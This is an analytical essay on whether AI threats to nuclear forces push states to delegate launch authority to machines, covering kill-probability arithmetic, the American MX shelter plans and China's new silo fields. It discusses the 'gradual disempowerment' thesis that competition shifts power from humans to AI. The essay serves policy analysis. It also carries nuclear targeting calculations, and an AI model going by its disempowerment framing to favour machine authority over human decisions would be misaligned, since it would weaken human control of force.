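# Cheap countermeasures or AI: how states can respond when AI threatens their nuclear forces

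## The question, and how the survival of a nuclear force is calculated

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a devastating nuclear response. The threat is credible only if some of the defender's weapons would still be usable after an attack. Strategists call retaliation with those weapons a second strike, and they measure survivability as the share of a nuclear force they expect to remain usable. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons, especially its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities.

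In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press gives physical reasons why counterforce has always been difficult. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and each one is so destructive that an attacker who misses even a few may suffer a catastrophe. Most missiles also get through defences. Since the 1980s, though, missiles have become far more accurate and sensors far more varied, and software now searches the sensor data for signs of hidden launchers. Press doubts that any one of these changes is transformative alone, but thinks that together they make a survivable force harder to build than it was a few decades ago.

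Some analysts expect AI to carry the trend much further. A state that fears for its nuclear weapons could then give AI a larger role in its military, perhaps including the decision to fire. It could also use older countermeasures, such as extra missiles, mobile launchers, buried shelters, decoys and submarines.

### An argument in four premises

The case for expecting AI to end up in control runs as follows:

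1. AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and destroy.
2. A state that faces this threat must respond.
3. Only AI adoption is an adequate response.
4. The AI that the state has to adopt includes machines with authority over the use of force.

If all four hold, rivalry between nuclear powers moves decisions from people to machines whether or not anyone wants that outcome.

The wider claim behind this comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI removes this need. It lists geopolitical competition among the pressures on governments, since countries that rely on humans for defence may fall behind states "willing to give more power to AI systems". It expects that those who resist will eventually lose their place to those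 who do not. But its passage on geopolitical competition is one short paragraph and works through no military case. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts gradual disempowerment among five catastrophic risks from AI, while *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Nuclear forces are a good place to look for that mechanism, because the pressure to compete is as strong there as anywhere and because one can count the weapons that survive.

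There is decent support for the premise that AI helps the attacker, but much less for any estimate of how much it helps. Press expects algorithms to keep getting better at finding faint patterns in noisy data, which is what a search for launchers requires. Loss was sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (2019). He objected that analysts have few pictures of real missile launchers and a great many of other trucks, so a program trained on them can score well by almost never reporting a launcher. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2019, so this weakness may have shrunk. His other objection, that nobody can confirm such a system works against a live enemy force without using it on one, has held up better.

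It is mostly true that a threatened state must respond. Press observes that almost all nuclear powers have wanted a force that was sure to be able to retaliate. The exception was China, which for years kept a vulnerable arsenal and said it needed nothing more, but it has since changed its mind.

The argument depends most on the last two premises, which the historical cases can test. States have feared for their nuclear forces before, and we can look at what they built or planned, what it cost, whether it worked, and who or what held the authority to fire afterwards.

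The best argument that fear for its nuclear forces would lead a state to delegate to autonomous systems predates the current generation of AI. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation is brittle in unfamiliar situations, so a state confident in its second strike has little reason to risk using it. The more a state doubts its second strike, the more attractive autonomous systems look. If decoys or a second set of silos can remove that doubt, the state loses much of its motive to delegate.

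### What an attacker has to defeat

The four main ways to base long-range nuclear weapons are in silos, on mobile launchers, on submarines and on bombers. A silo is an underground concrete shaft that holds one missile. Its location is known, so its survival depends on its strength. A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, and its survival depends on being somewhere else when the attack arrives. Missile submarines hide in the ocean for months at a time. Bombers are exposed on their runways, but a government can scatter them to other airfields in a crisis.

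States mix these differently. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and interviews on global risks, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy described the main cases. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers, Britain has only submarines, and Russia and China also drive missiles around on trucks. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by Press and Keir Lieber, names the basic strategies behind these forces as hardening, concealment and redundancy. Redundancy means having more weapons, of more kinds, than the enemy can deal with.

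Lalwani described three ways to defeat retaliation. The attacker can destroy the weapons, cut the links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders, or intercept the missiles that survive. An attacker may well combine them. A cyberattack that delays the order to fire gives the attacker more time to hunt trucks and submarines, and every launcher destroyed on the ground leaves fewer missiles to intercept.

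Cutting a state's command links would not necessarily stop it from retaliating. The American command network has more than 150 component systems, and some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres down, too deep for even a direct hit by a large weapon to destroy. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. This protects against the loss of command at almost no cost and leaves the decision with people.

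### Using AI without delegating to it

"Adopting AI" can mean several things for a military, and the argument needs them kept apart.

One use of AI is industrial. Engineers use it to design missiles, satellites or decoys and to run the factories that make them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, predicts that this use could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. Another use is analysis and warning, where software sorts satellite pictures, combines sonar readings, or alerts an officer to what looks like a launch. The last is authority to fire, where a machine makes a decision about the use of force that a person used to make. Only this last use is delegation, so a missile designed entirely by AI but launched by a president does not involve delegation.

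The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) instead sorts AI's nuclear effects into those on command and control, those on the balance of nuclear forces, and those that come through conventional weapons. This is a sensible way to classify risks, but it is less useful here because command and control includes both a program that helps an officer read a radar screen and a program that launches missiles.

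Automated warning can move a state some way toward machine control without changing who is allowed to fire. Horowitz and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency of people to surrender their own judgement to a system's output, and worry about it most in a crisis. A leader who has ten minutes to decide, and only a classifier's output as evidence, may not exercise much of their authority. This falls short of delegation because the leader can still refuse. But the same paper also expects well-designed systems to process information faster and so give leaders more time.

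A state can therefore need AI without needing to delegate decisions to it. It might need machine analysis of its own exposure to keep its launchers hidden, or automated factories to afford enough decoys, and still not delegate any decision to fire. In that case the premise that only AI will do would be true, but the premise about delegation would be false.

### Cheap compared with what?

"Cheap" is just as ambiguous. In the debate over nuclear forces, the usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. A countermeasure is cheap in this sense when it costs less than the attacker's reply. In Pimpale's example from the old argument over missile defence, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The ratio is ten to one in favour of the side building missiles, and the side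 building interceptors will run out of money first. Pimpale also argues that a large AI lead could reverse the ratio.

It can also be cheap compared with the AI that would do the same job. Lalwani gave 80,000 Hours very simple examples, such as netting over roads and dummy vehicles that look and move like launchers. Winter-Levy added faster trucks. None of these requires the defender to match the attacker's technology, which matters a great deal for a state that is behind in AI and has no prospect of catching up.

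Voters or landowners can also block a countermeasure that has a favorable cost-exchange ratio and is far simpler than any AI system. Road-mobile missiles would have made military sense for the United States, and Press still thinks they would improve its force. Winter-Levy says that the country has none because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles driving around their cities, and that money had little to do with it.

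Dollar costs also don't measure how long a countermeasure takes to put in place. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses these figures to argue that if AI speeds up an adversary's research enough, a defender working at this pace may be unable to stay ahead. This argument applies much more to submarines than to netting.

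### The odds against one silo

How much protection does a countermeasure buy? For a single fixed target the standard answer needs only two numbers. The lethal radius is the distance within which the warhead destroys the target. The aiming error, or circular error probable, is the radius of the circle that catches half of all shots. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, gives the probability that one warhead destroys the target:

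Kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ aiming error)²)

The formula assumes that shots scatter evenly around the target, and that the warhead always destroys a target inside the lethal radius and never one outside it. If the lethal radius equals the aiming error, the kill probability is 0.5, as it should be. If the lethal radius is one and a half times the error, the exponent is 2.25 and the kill probability is about 0.79. Halving the error then raises the ratio to 3, the exponent to 9, and the kill probability to about 0.998.

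Because the ratio is squared, accuracy matters more than nearly any other factor. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by four, while doubling the explosive yield multiplies it by only about 1.6. In Washburn's approximation for blast damage, the exponent is inversely proportional to the three-quarters power of the pressure a silo can withstand. Offsetting one halving of the enemy's error therefore requires a silo more than six times as strong, so one built for 2,000 pounds per square inch would need to withstand nearly 13,000.

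Attackers have already achieved that halving and more. Press puts the error of the best American ballistic missile at 183 metres in the mid-1980s and the average at 90 to 120 metres by 2010. On his figures, two Minuteman III warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now. The Belfer Center brief shows a much larger rise for a single submarine-launched American warhead, from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017. Most of these gains came from better gyroscopes, fuzes and knowledge of the submarine's position at launch, and AI had little to do with them.

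Real missiles also fail, and however accurate a missile is, its chance of destroying a target cannot exceed its chance of working. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, analysed the Soviet threat to American silos that alarmed Washington at the time. With a lethal radius of 300 metres and an error of 250 metres, one warhead had a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo and two had an 86 per cent chance. If a quarter of Soviet missiles malfunctioned, the figure for two warheads fell to 72 per cent. In an attack on 1,000 silos, about 280 would then survive instead of about 140.

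An attacker can improve its chance of destroying a silo by firing more warheads at it. If the shots are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. If one in ten of the very accurate warheads described above malfunctions, a single shot succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and three shots about 99.9 per cent. For most of the nuclear age, planners could not count on the third shot because the first explosions tended to wreck the warheads arriving behind them, an effect known as fratricide. Press thinks that better accuracy has largely removed this limit. Even so, the attacker in this example needs three warheads for every silo, so if the defender digs a hundred more silos, as China has done several times over since 2020, the attacker needs three hundred more warheads. Whether the extra silos are worthwhile for the defender depends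 on what each one costs and whether it contains a missile.

The calculation is different for mobile launchers, because the attacker's main uncertainty is the target's location. If a truck could be anywhere within a large area, a warhead aimed into that area at random destroys it with a probability equal to the warhead's lethal area divided by the area of uncertainty. If surveillance shrinks the area to a tenth, the attacker needs about a tenth as many warheads. Winter-Levy was describing this effect when he told 80,000 Hours that AI could cut the area to be attacked by orders of magnitude. The defender can enlarge the area by using faster trucks. On open ground, the area a truck might have reached since the last sighting grows with the square of its speed, so a truck twice as fast is four times as hard to hit (roads and bridges reduce the gain). The defender can also use decoys. With nine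 convincing decoys for each real launcher, the attacker faces ten possible targets instead of one.

### From one launcher to the whole force

A disarming strike has to destroy every launcher at once, which is much harder than destroying nearly all of them. If an attacker has the same probability of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is that probability raised to the hundredth power.

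| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving, of 100 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that can destroy, on average, 95 of every 100 launchers has an extraordinary military capability, but it has almost no chance of destroying all 100. To have a 90 per cent chance of doing so, it needs a probability of about 0.999 of destroying each launcher.

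Missile defence relaxes the requirement. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead, without decoys, and interceptors stop four in five, each launcher's chance of surviving and landing its warhead is 0.05 × 0.2, or one in a hundred. The chance that nothing lands then rises from 0.6 per cent to about 37 per cent. This is why Russia and China care about American interceptors that could never stop a full attack. It is also why decoy warheads are worth having, and Winter-Levy says they are often much cheaper to add than interceptors.

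Submarines are a special case because so few are at sea. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each of five boats, it has a 77 per cent chance of sinking all five. But a single boat that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads.

The table assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others. That is fair for many things that can go wrong in an attack, such as a faulty fuze or a truck that happens to be under a bridge, but not for a breakthrough in sensing, which could expose every launcher at once. For example, a new satellite radar could have a 95 per cent chance of finding every launcher in the country, and otherwise find none because the defender has learned to fool it. Each launcher would still face a 95 per cent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors would still be five. But the chance that none survives would rise from 0.6 per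 cent to 95 per cent.

Less extreme cases are also dangerous for the defender. Suppose the attacker has an even chance of having a sensor that lets it destroy each launcher with probability 0.999, and that without the sensor the probability is 0.901. The average is again five survivors, but the chance that no launcher survives is about 45 per cent. A defender who plans by the average will miss this risk. Launchers can also be lost together without advanced technology. According to Pimpale, China and Russia disperse their mobile launchers in times of high alert. Launchers still parked together when a surprise attack arrives would survive or be destroyed together.

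Shared errors can also make an attack fail. Bunn and Tsipis made this their main objection to contemporary fears of a Soviet strike on American silos. If a slightly wrong model of gravity or an unexpected wind pushes every warhead aimed at a missile field in the same direction, then 2,000 warheads amount to "only a single trial" of that error. They concluded that Soviet leaders could not reasonably count on destroying much more than half of the silos, and that an attacker must consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. In the radar example, all 100 launchers survive one time in twenty. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion about AI, that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible but not certain enough to justify the risk.

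Much therefore depends on whether the attacker can know that its sensor works. It can rehearse the search, though not the whole strike. Press describes American forces doing this for decades, learning the habits of Soviet submarines and practising on boats that were out on ordinary patrols. He also warns that a submarine force can go from the safest part of an arsenal to the most exposed without any sign of the change.

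A state can guard against a shared weakness by owning weapons that do not share it. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of eliminating the silos, the same for the trucks and the same for the submarines has a 73 per cent chance of eliminating all three, provided the methods are unrelated. Hunting down the trucks may also take long enough to warn the rest of the force. Press therefore recommends a mix of hardened and mobile weapons. He thinks such a force can still deter without launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before enemy warheads land. He also does not call for delegating anything to machines.

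### How many survivors are enough?

Suppose five launchers survive. Has deterrence failed? Specialists have argued over this since the 1960s, and no formula settles it.

One extreme is assured destruction. In 1964 the American defence secretary Robert McNamara said that deterrence should rest on a threat to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) recounts. Five warheads could not do nearly that much damage. At the other extreme, theorists whom Press calls optimists hold that a modest chance of losing a city or two will stop any sane government. The pessimists reply that deterrence has to work even against leaders who are desperate or enraged. Governments have sided with the pessimists in planning their own arsenals, which is some evidence for their view, though the armed forces that advise governments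 have their own reasons for wanting more weapons.

The number of warheads that must survive also depends on what they must hit. Lieber and Press (2023) suggest in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* that Washington could avoid a new arms race by reconsidering, among other things, its ban on deliberately targeting civilians. The suggestion is grim, but a threat against cities does need far fewer surviving warheads than a threat against several hundred silos.

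The aim of damage limitation is to destroy enough enemy weapons to reduce retaliation, though not to prevent it. Five surviving launchers would be a disaster for a government that attacked in peacetime, but a government convinced that a hundred missiles were about to arrive anyway might accept that outcome. A force can therefore be safe in ordinary times and still be a tempting target in a crisis. Loss doubts that AI can ever give the certainty a disarming strike requires, but he thinks it could make counterforce "good enough" for leaders who believe war has already come, and he expects rivals to hedge against that.

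The United States still gives damage limitation a role in its strategy and keeps the forces to carry it out, according to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR 2026). James Acton, in *Optimal Deterrence*, argues that it should drop the policy. He contends that enemy weapons are too hard to destroy for the policy to save much, and that every new Chinese or Russian launcher creates a demand for more American warheads, which in turn prompts more launchers. Worse, an adversary that fears for its weapons may use some of them early. Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security (2024) would also settle for a small and highly survivable force with no counterforce role. Fetter and Glaser (2005), in *Counterforce Revisited*, took a position in between. They argued that planning to limit damage might be worth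 the dangers against a small arsenal, under a narrow set of conditions, but should never encourage a bolder foreign policy.

The disagreement changes what counts as a successful countermeasure. If the defender adds 100 launchers of the same kind to the 100 that each face a 95 per cent chance of destruction, the average number of survivors rises from five to ten, assuming the outcomes are independent. An optimist would call the purchase unnecessary, while by McNamara's standard ten warheads are still far too few. An attacker hoping to limit damage would face twice the expected retaliation and twice as many targets.

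## American plans to hide or bury missiles in the 1970s and 1980s

In the 1970s the United States kept about a thousand land-based missiles, mostly Minuteman missiles, in silos whose positions the Soviet Union knew. For years Soviet warheads were too inaccurate to threaten the silos. Then accuracy improved, and the Soviet Union began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Its largest, the SS-18, could carry ten, enough to aim two at each of five silos. Defence Secretary Harold Brown, quoted in *Insuring Survivability* (1980), expected that "within a year or two" a fairly small part of the Soviet missile force could threaten most American silos. By 1983, according to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), Soviet land-based missiles carried over 5,000 warheads. Aiming two at each of the 1,047 American silos would have used about two-fifths of them. Bunn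 and Tsipis doubted that Soviet leaders could count on such an attack succeeding, but the American government planned as if they could.

The Air Force's next missile, the MX, was an even better target. It weighed nearly 100 tons and carried ten warheads, so in an ordinary silo an attacker could use two warheads to destroy ten. In *MX Missile Basing* (1981), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, compared eleven ways to base the missile. The office considered five of them feasible and none free of serious drawbacks.

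### The shelter plan

In September 1979 President Carter chose to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the valleys of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, with decoys in the other 22. A truck 200 feet long, weighing 800 tons when loaded, would shuffle missile and decoys between them. An attacker who did not know which shelter was full would have to hit all 23. (China may now be using empty silos as decoys in a similar way.)

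The shelters could be much weaker than silos, because each had to survive only explosions at neighbouring shelters. They stood about a mile apart, and a shelter built for 600 pounds per square inch can survive a one-megaton explosion more than about 1,800 feet away. The designers arranged the shelters in hexagons and left the middle of each hexagon empty, because shock waves from explosions at the six corners would meet there.

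### Keeping the full shelters secret

All this depended on keeping secret which shelters held missiles, and OTA listed ten kinds of physical evidence that might reveal it. A loaded truck would tilt the ground slightly and send out seismic waves that travel for miles. The missile's equipment would give off heat and noise, and its metal would disturb the local magnetic field. Fuel and coolant would release traces of vapour, and the warheads would emit gamma rays and neutrons.

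The main remedy was a dummy load, an arch of reinforced concrete that weighed 250 tons, the same as the missile with its launcher. It matched the real load's centre of gravity and magnetic field, and rolled on the same running gear. Engineers could also shield the warheads, run dummy electrical loads in the empty shelters and play recorded noise. When a missile came back from maintenance, the truck would stop at all 23 shelters and either deposit it or pretend to. The crew had to take the same time and use the same equipment at each stop, and avoid saying anything that would reveal whether they had left the missile there.

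The danger from each signal depended heavily on how far away it could be detected. The magnetic disturbance falls with the cube of distance, so it is more than a million times stronger at 100 feet than at two miles. A spy relying on it would need thousands of hidden sensors, which security patrols might find. The roads were more vulnerable because the public could go anywhere outside the 2.5-acre fence around each shelter. If the truck's load could be identified, one sensor buried halfway along a cluster's road could show which half held the missile. A signal visible from a satellite would be the most dangerous, because it could expose every missile at once. OTA also worried that an enemy might find a pattern by combining many small observations, which an attacker would now use software to do.

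OTA knew of no physical law that made the concealment impossible, but nobody had tested it at full scale. The United States also might not notice if the Soviet Union found out where the missiles were. The trucks could reshuffle the whole force in 9 to 12 hours. Reshuffling would defeat a spy network that had taken months to find the missiles, but not a sensor that could find them again immediately.

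Arms control required the United States to prove how many missiles it had without revealing where they were. The SALT II treaty limited missile launchers, and each country was to check the other's compliance by satellite. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Workers would assemble each missile slowly in the open and take it to its cluster by a single special road, and earth barriers would prevent anyone from moving it to another cluster unseen.

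To check a cluster, the crew would secretly take the missile to the maintenance building and leave a dummy in every shelter. They would then clear five feet of soil from each roof, lift out two concrete plugs and leave the holes open for two days. Notches in each dummy would line up with the holes, so a satellite could see through the dummy and confirm that the shelter held no missile. The procedure would take a week. The missile would then go back to one of the 23 shelters, and only the Americans would know which.

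### What an attack would have cost

OTA assumed that a Soviet warhead had a 0.85 chance of working and destroying the shelter it was aimed at. An attack with one warhead on each of the 4,600 shelters would destroy 170 missiles on average, leaving 30 missiles with 300 warheads. The attacker would therefore use about 2.7 warheads for each American warhead destroyed.

The table extends this calculation on the assumption that the attacker cannot see which shelters the first wave destroyed and that explosions do not disable later warheads.

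| What the attacker knows | Warheads used | Missiles surviving, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,700 | 100 |
| Nothing | 4,600 | 30 |
| Nothing | 7,000 | 17 |
| Nothing | 9,200 | 4 or 5 |
| Which half of each cluster is empty | 2,300 | 30 |
| Every full shelter | 200 | 30 |
| Every full shelter | 400 | 4 or 5 |

Building more warheads is a slow and expensive way to beat the shelters. An attacker that learned which shelters held missiles would need only 200 warheads instead of 4,600. Because every cluster used the same dummy, a single flaw in the dummy's design could expose all 200 missiles.

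### Shelters against warheads

Planners sized the system on the assumption that a treaty would limit the Soviet Union to roughly 3,000 warheads for use against the MX. OTA estimated that if Soviet forces instead kept growing as they had in the 1970s, the Soviet Union would have 6,000 to 7,000 such warheads by 1990 and 11,000 to 12,000 by 1995. For 100 missiles to survive, the United States would then need 8,250 shelters by 1990 and 12,500 by 1995, along with more missiles. Building the system and running it to 2000 would cost $43.5 billion at the original size, $62.4 billion at the 1990 size and $82.6 billion at the 1995 size, in 1980 dollars.

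On these figures, the United States would have paid just over $4 million for each warhead the Soviet Union added. OTA did not say what a warhead cost the Soviet Union, but Soviet engineers could have put more, smaller warheads on their existing heavy missiles. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces later doubted that shelters were clearly cheaper than the warheads they were meant to absorb. So the cost-exchange ratio, which usually favours hiding, may have been no better than even.

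The government also had to decide before it knew how many shelters it would need. To have enough soon after 1990, it had to choose the faster building rate by 1983 or 1984, before it could know what the Soviet Union would build. A large, fast programme might have persuaded Soviet leaders not to compete, but the Americans would have learned whether it had worked only after spending most of the money.

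Missile defence offered a cheaper way to expand. The Army proposed hiding a radar and interceptors in one shelter of each cluster, where they would protect only the shelter with the missile. The attacker, not knowing which shelter that was, would have to send two warheads to each, so destroying one missile would take 46 warheads instead of 23. Congress's budget office estimated the saving at about 10 per cent against the 1990 threat. But the defence unit would have to look exactly like a missile or a dummy from outside and operate amid nuclear explosions, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences would have to be changed.

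The cheapest option was to leave the MX in ordinary silos and plan for launch on warning. OTA thought this could save about $20 billion, but a president would have only minutes to decide, relying on remote sensors. OTA asked whether the president could always be reached, or would have to delegate the decision to another person who could be. None of the basing plans it compared gave a machine the authority to fire.

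### Land, water and neighbours

The fences would have enclosed less than 35 square miles, but the whole system would have spread over 12,000 to 15,000 square miles and included about 8,000 miles of road. OTA expected construction to tear up at least 200 square miles of desert. Native plants there recover very slowly, and a weed that is poor forage and may poison livestock tends to replace them. The damage could therefore spread much further, and thousands of square miles of grazing land might be lost permanently.

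Water was a smaller problem than it first appeared. Construction would need about 45,000 acre-feet in the peak year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot), compared with about 900,000 already allocated to users in the area each year. But replanting the damaged land might take more than 3 million acre-feet.

As many as 250,000 people, counting construction workers and those who followed them, could move into a region chosen because few people lived there. Ranchers held grazing permits on the land, miners held claims, and the Western Shoshone argued that they had never ceded much of it. Prospectors posed a problem because their instruments measured the same magnetic and chemical traces that the Air Force was trying to hide. The shelters would also be targets for thousands of warheads. OTA calculated that fallout from an attack on the shelters alone could kill from under 5 million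 to over 20 million people, depending on the wind.

Opposition reached Washington early, when Senators Laxalt of Nevada and Garn of Utah asked for the hearings that the Senate Appropriations Committee published as *MX Missile Basing Mode* (1980). *The MX Weapon System*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that it was uncertain whether the Air Force could get the land, water and electricity. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, the Reagan administration took office wanting the missile but uneasy about the politics of the shelters, and in March 1981 it set up a panel to review the basing options. Reagan cancelled the shelter plan that October.

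### Closely spaced silos and deep tunnels

His administration then proposed putting 100 missiles in 100 silos built close together. The first explosions over the field were meant to shield the remaining silos through fratricide. The plan needed far less land than the shelters. But one warhead might destroy two neighbouring silos unless engineers could make them much stronger than any yet built, and nobody fully understood fratricide. Congress was not persuaded and asked for a report on the alternatives.

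Another proposal was to bury the missiles thousands of feet down inside a mesa, a flat-topped mountain with steep sides. Crews would live there with fuel cells and supplies for perhaps a year or more. Getting the missiles out was the main difficulty. The enemy could destroy exits finished in advance, and the builders could not expect to keep hidden exits secret for decades. They would therefore stop the tunnels a short distance from the cliff face. After the order to launch, boring machines would dig through the remaining rock, and each missile would be carried out on its own transporter.

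Digging missiles out of deep tunnels would take days or perhaps weeks. OTA thought such a force would be very hard to destroy, however accurate or numerous the enemy's warheads became, although shifting rock might cut its communication cables. The delay would have been tolerable if the missiles were only for retaliation, and it would have given leaders much more time to think than firing on warning. But the Air Force wanted the MX to hit Soviet silos and bunkers promptly, which missiles in deep tunnels could not do. The commission that Reagan appointed in 1983 added that the design work would take too long for deployment that decade.

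### The Scowcroft Commission and Midgetman

The commission, usually called the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, the retired general Brent Scowcroft, reported in April 1983. It rejected the question of how to make large land-based missiles survive on their own, which had occupied planners for a decade, and argued that silos and bombers protected each other. If Soviet submarines struck the bomber bases as early as they could, more than a quarter of an hour would pass before the slower land-based warheads reached the silos, and the United States could launch its missiles in that time. If the Soviet Union delayed the submarine attack so that everything landed together, most of the alert bombers would already be in the air. The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on a president's decision in those fifteen minutes.

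The President's Commission on Strategic Forces recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, which would cost $14.6 billion over five years, compared with $22.9 billion for closely spaced silos. It did not claim that this made the missiles safe, and expected that fixed silos might not remain reasonably survivable past the end of the century. It supported the MX because the missile could threaten hardened Soviet targets, and because cancelling it after spending $5 billion would look weak and give up a bargaining chip. In *Leaning on Scowcroft*, Miller called the report "a shrewdly crafted political package" designed to appeal to several groups.

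For the longer term, the commission proposed a missile of about 15 tons with a single warhead, which became known as Midgetman. A truck could carry it, and an attacker who hit one would destroy only one warhead, compared with ten on an MX. OTA estimated that a vehicle carrying the MX would weigh 250 to 300 tons and probably would not fit under highway bridges. If launchers suited to roads were scattered over 80,000 miles of highway, an attacker who could not track them would need about 13,000 one-megaton warheads to be sure of destroying them all.

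Since nuclear missiles on public highways were unattractive, the commission favoured keeping Midgetman on military bases, in launchers built to resist blast. These needed to be very strong. Even if they could withstand 15 pounds per square inch, which OTA considered high for a vehicle, one such warhead would destroy every launcher within an area of 16 square miles, so about 1,100 could cover all the main military land in the Southwest. Midgetman was also expensive per warhead, because each warhead needed its own missile and guidance system. President George H. W. Bush cancelled it in January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved.

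### What stopped the plans

Reagan endorsed the plan for 100 MX missiles near Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Congress later cut the number to 50. The Air Force put them in Minuteman silos, the kind that earlier basing plans were meant to avoid, and retired the last missile in 2005.

The closely spaced silos were abandoned mainly for engineering reasons, since they relied on effects nobody could test properly. Engineering does not explain the end of the shelters, because Reagan cancelled them before anyone had tried the concealment at full scale. Nor does their initial price, since OTA estimated that a fleet of 51 small submarines carrying the MX would cost about $39 billion, not much less than the shelters. But unlike the shelters' cost, the submarines' cost would not rise with every new Soviet warhead.

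Local opposition was probably the immediate reason the shelter plan failed. The plan needed an enormous area of land and the consent of politicians from western states, and both were harder to get because the shelters might have to keep expanding indefinitely. Governments override local opposition when they think survival is at stake, but the United States did not have to. It already had 34 missile submarines with about 5,000 warheads, as well as its bombers, so it could still retaliate even if it failed to protect its silos for a decade.

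## Chinese missile silos built since 2020

China began digging missile silos in its deserts in March 2020 and now has about 320, finished or under construction. Researchers outside government found them in commercial satellite images in 2021, before Beijing had announced anything. The United States once spent a decade planning to hide missiles in its own deserts but never did so.

China has also built more warheads. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, estimates that it had about 290 in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, and has about 620 today. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. This buildup is the largest recent attempt by any state to protect a nuclear force from a stronger opponent, and it relies mainly on concrete silos.

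### Three fields in the desert

The most detailed public count comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that publishes regular estimates of the world's arsenals. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, give these figures:

| Field | Location | Silos | Area (square km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Gansu province | 120 | 1,110 |
| Hami | Eastern Xinjiang | 110 | 1,030 |
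| Yulin | West of Ordos, Inner Mongolia | 90 | 830 |

The silos stand about three kilometres apart, too far for one American warhead to destroy two. Together the fields cover less than a tenth of the area planned for the MX shelters. They are deeper inside China than nearly all its other known intercontinental missile bases, and American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them. China's planners also did not have to overcome opposition from a politician like Senator Laxalt.

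These silos are for missiles of the DF-31 family, which burn solid fuel, so crews can fire them quickly. Each missile probably carries one warhead. China is also adding 30 silos in mountains further east for the DF-5, an older, larger missile that burns liquid fuel. This will raise the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American land-based force.

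Construction around the silos continues. Asia Times reports that Reuters found more than 80 concrete launch pads near the Hami field, and two octagonal command centres linked to the pads by dirt roads and fibre-optic cable. The pads could hold mobile launchers, air-defence batteries or jamming equipment. If they hold mobile launchers, an attacker at Hami will have to search for trucks as well as target the silos.

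### Empty silos and faulty lids

A finished silo may be empty. In its 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos. Kristensen and colleagues examined pictures from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading at any of the fields, though commercial satellites could have missed it. The Pentagon also counts 550 fixed and mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, which would leave many launchers empty.

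A missile in a silo does not necessarily have a warhead either. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, many of them at a central site in the Qinling mountains, and would move them to the missiles in a crisis. Crews have dug underground complexes at Hami and are still tunnelling at Yumen, and these could become local warhead stores. The Rocket Force operates the missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi Jinping would give it warheads in normal times, because he has been purging its commanders for corruption.

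The corruption may have affected the silos too. In early 2024, press reports described an American intelligence finding that some silo lids did not work well enough for the missiles to launch effectively. That April and May, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen. They were too low to load missiles underneath, so crews were most likely repairing or replacing the lids. The Pentagon thinks repairs have probably left the force more ready than before. Still, a bad lid design used across a field could keep every missile in it from launching, including those that survived an attack.

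The often-repeated forecast that China will have 1,000 warheads by 2030 is less certain than it sounds. It seems to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, but the Pentagon reported that production then slowed. China's stockpile took about seven years to grow from 290 to 620 warheads, or about 47 a year, and would have to grow by about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. American agencies have overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still counted only a little over 200.

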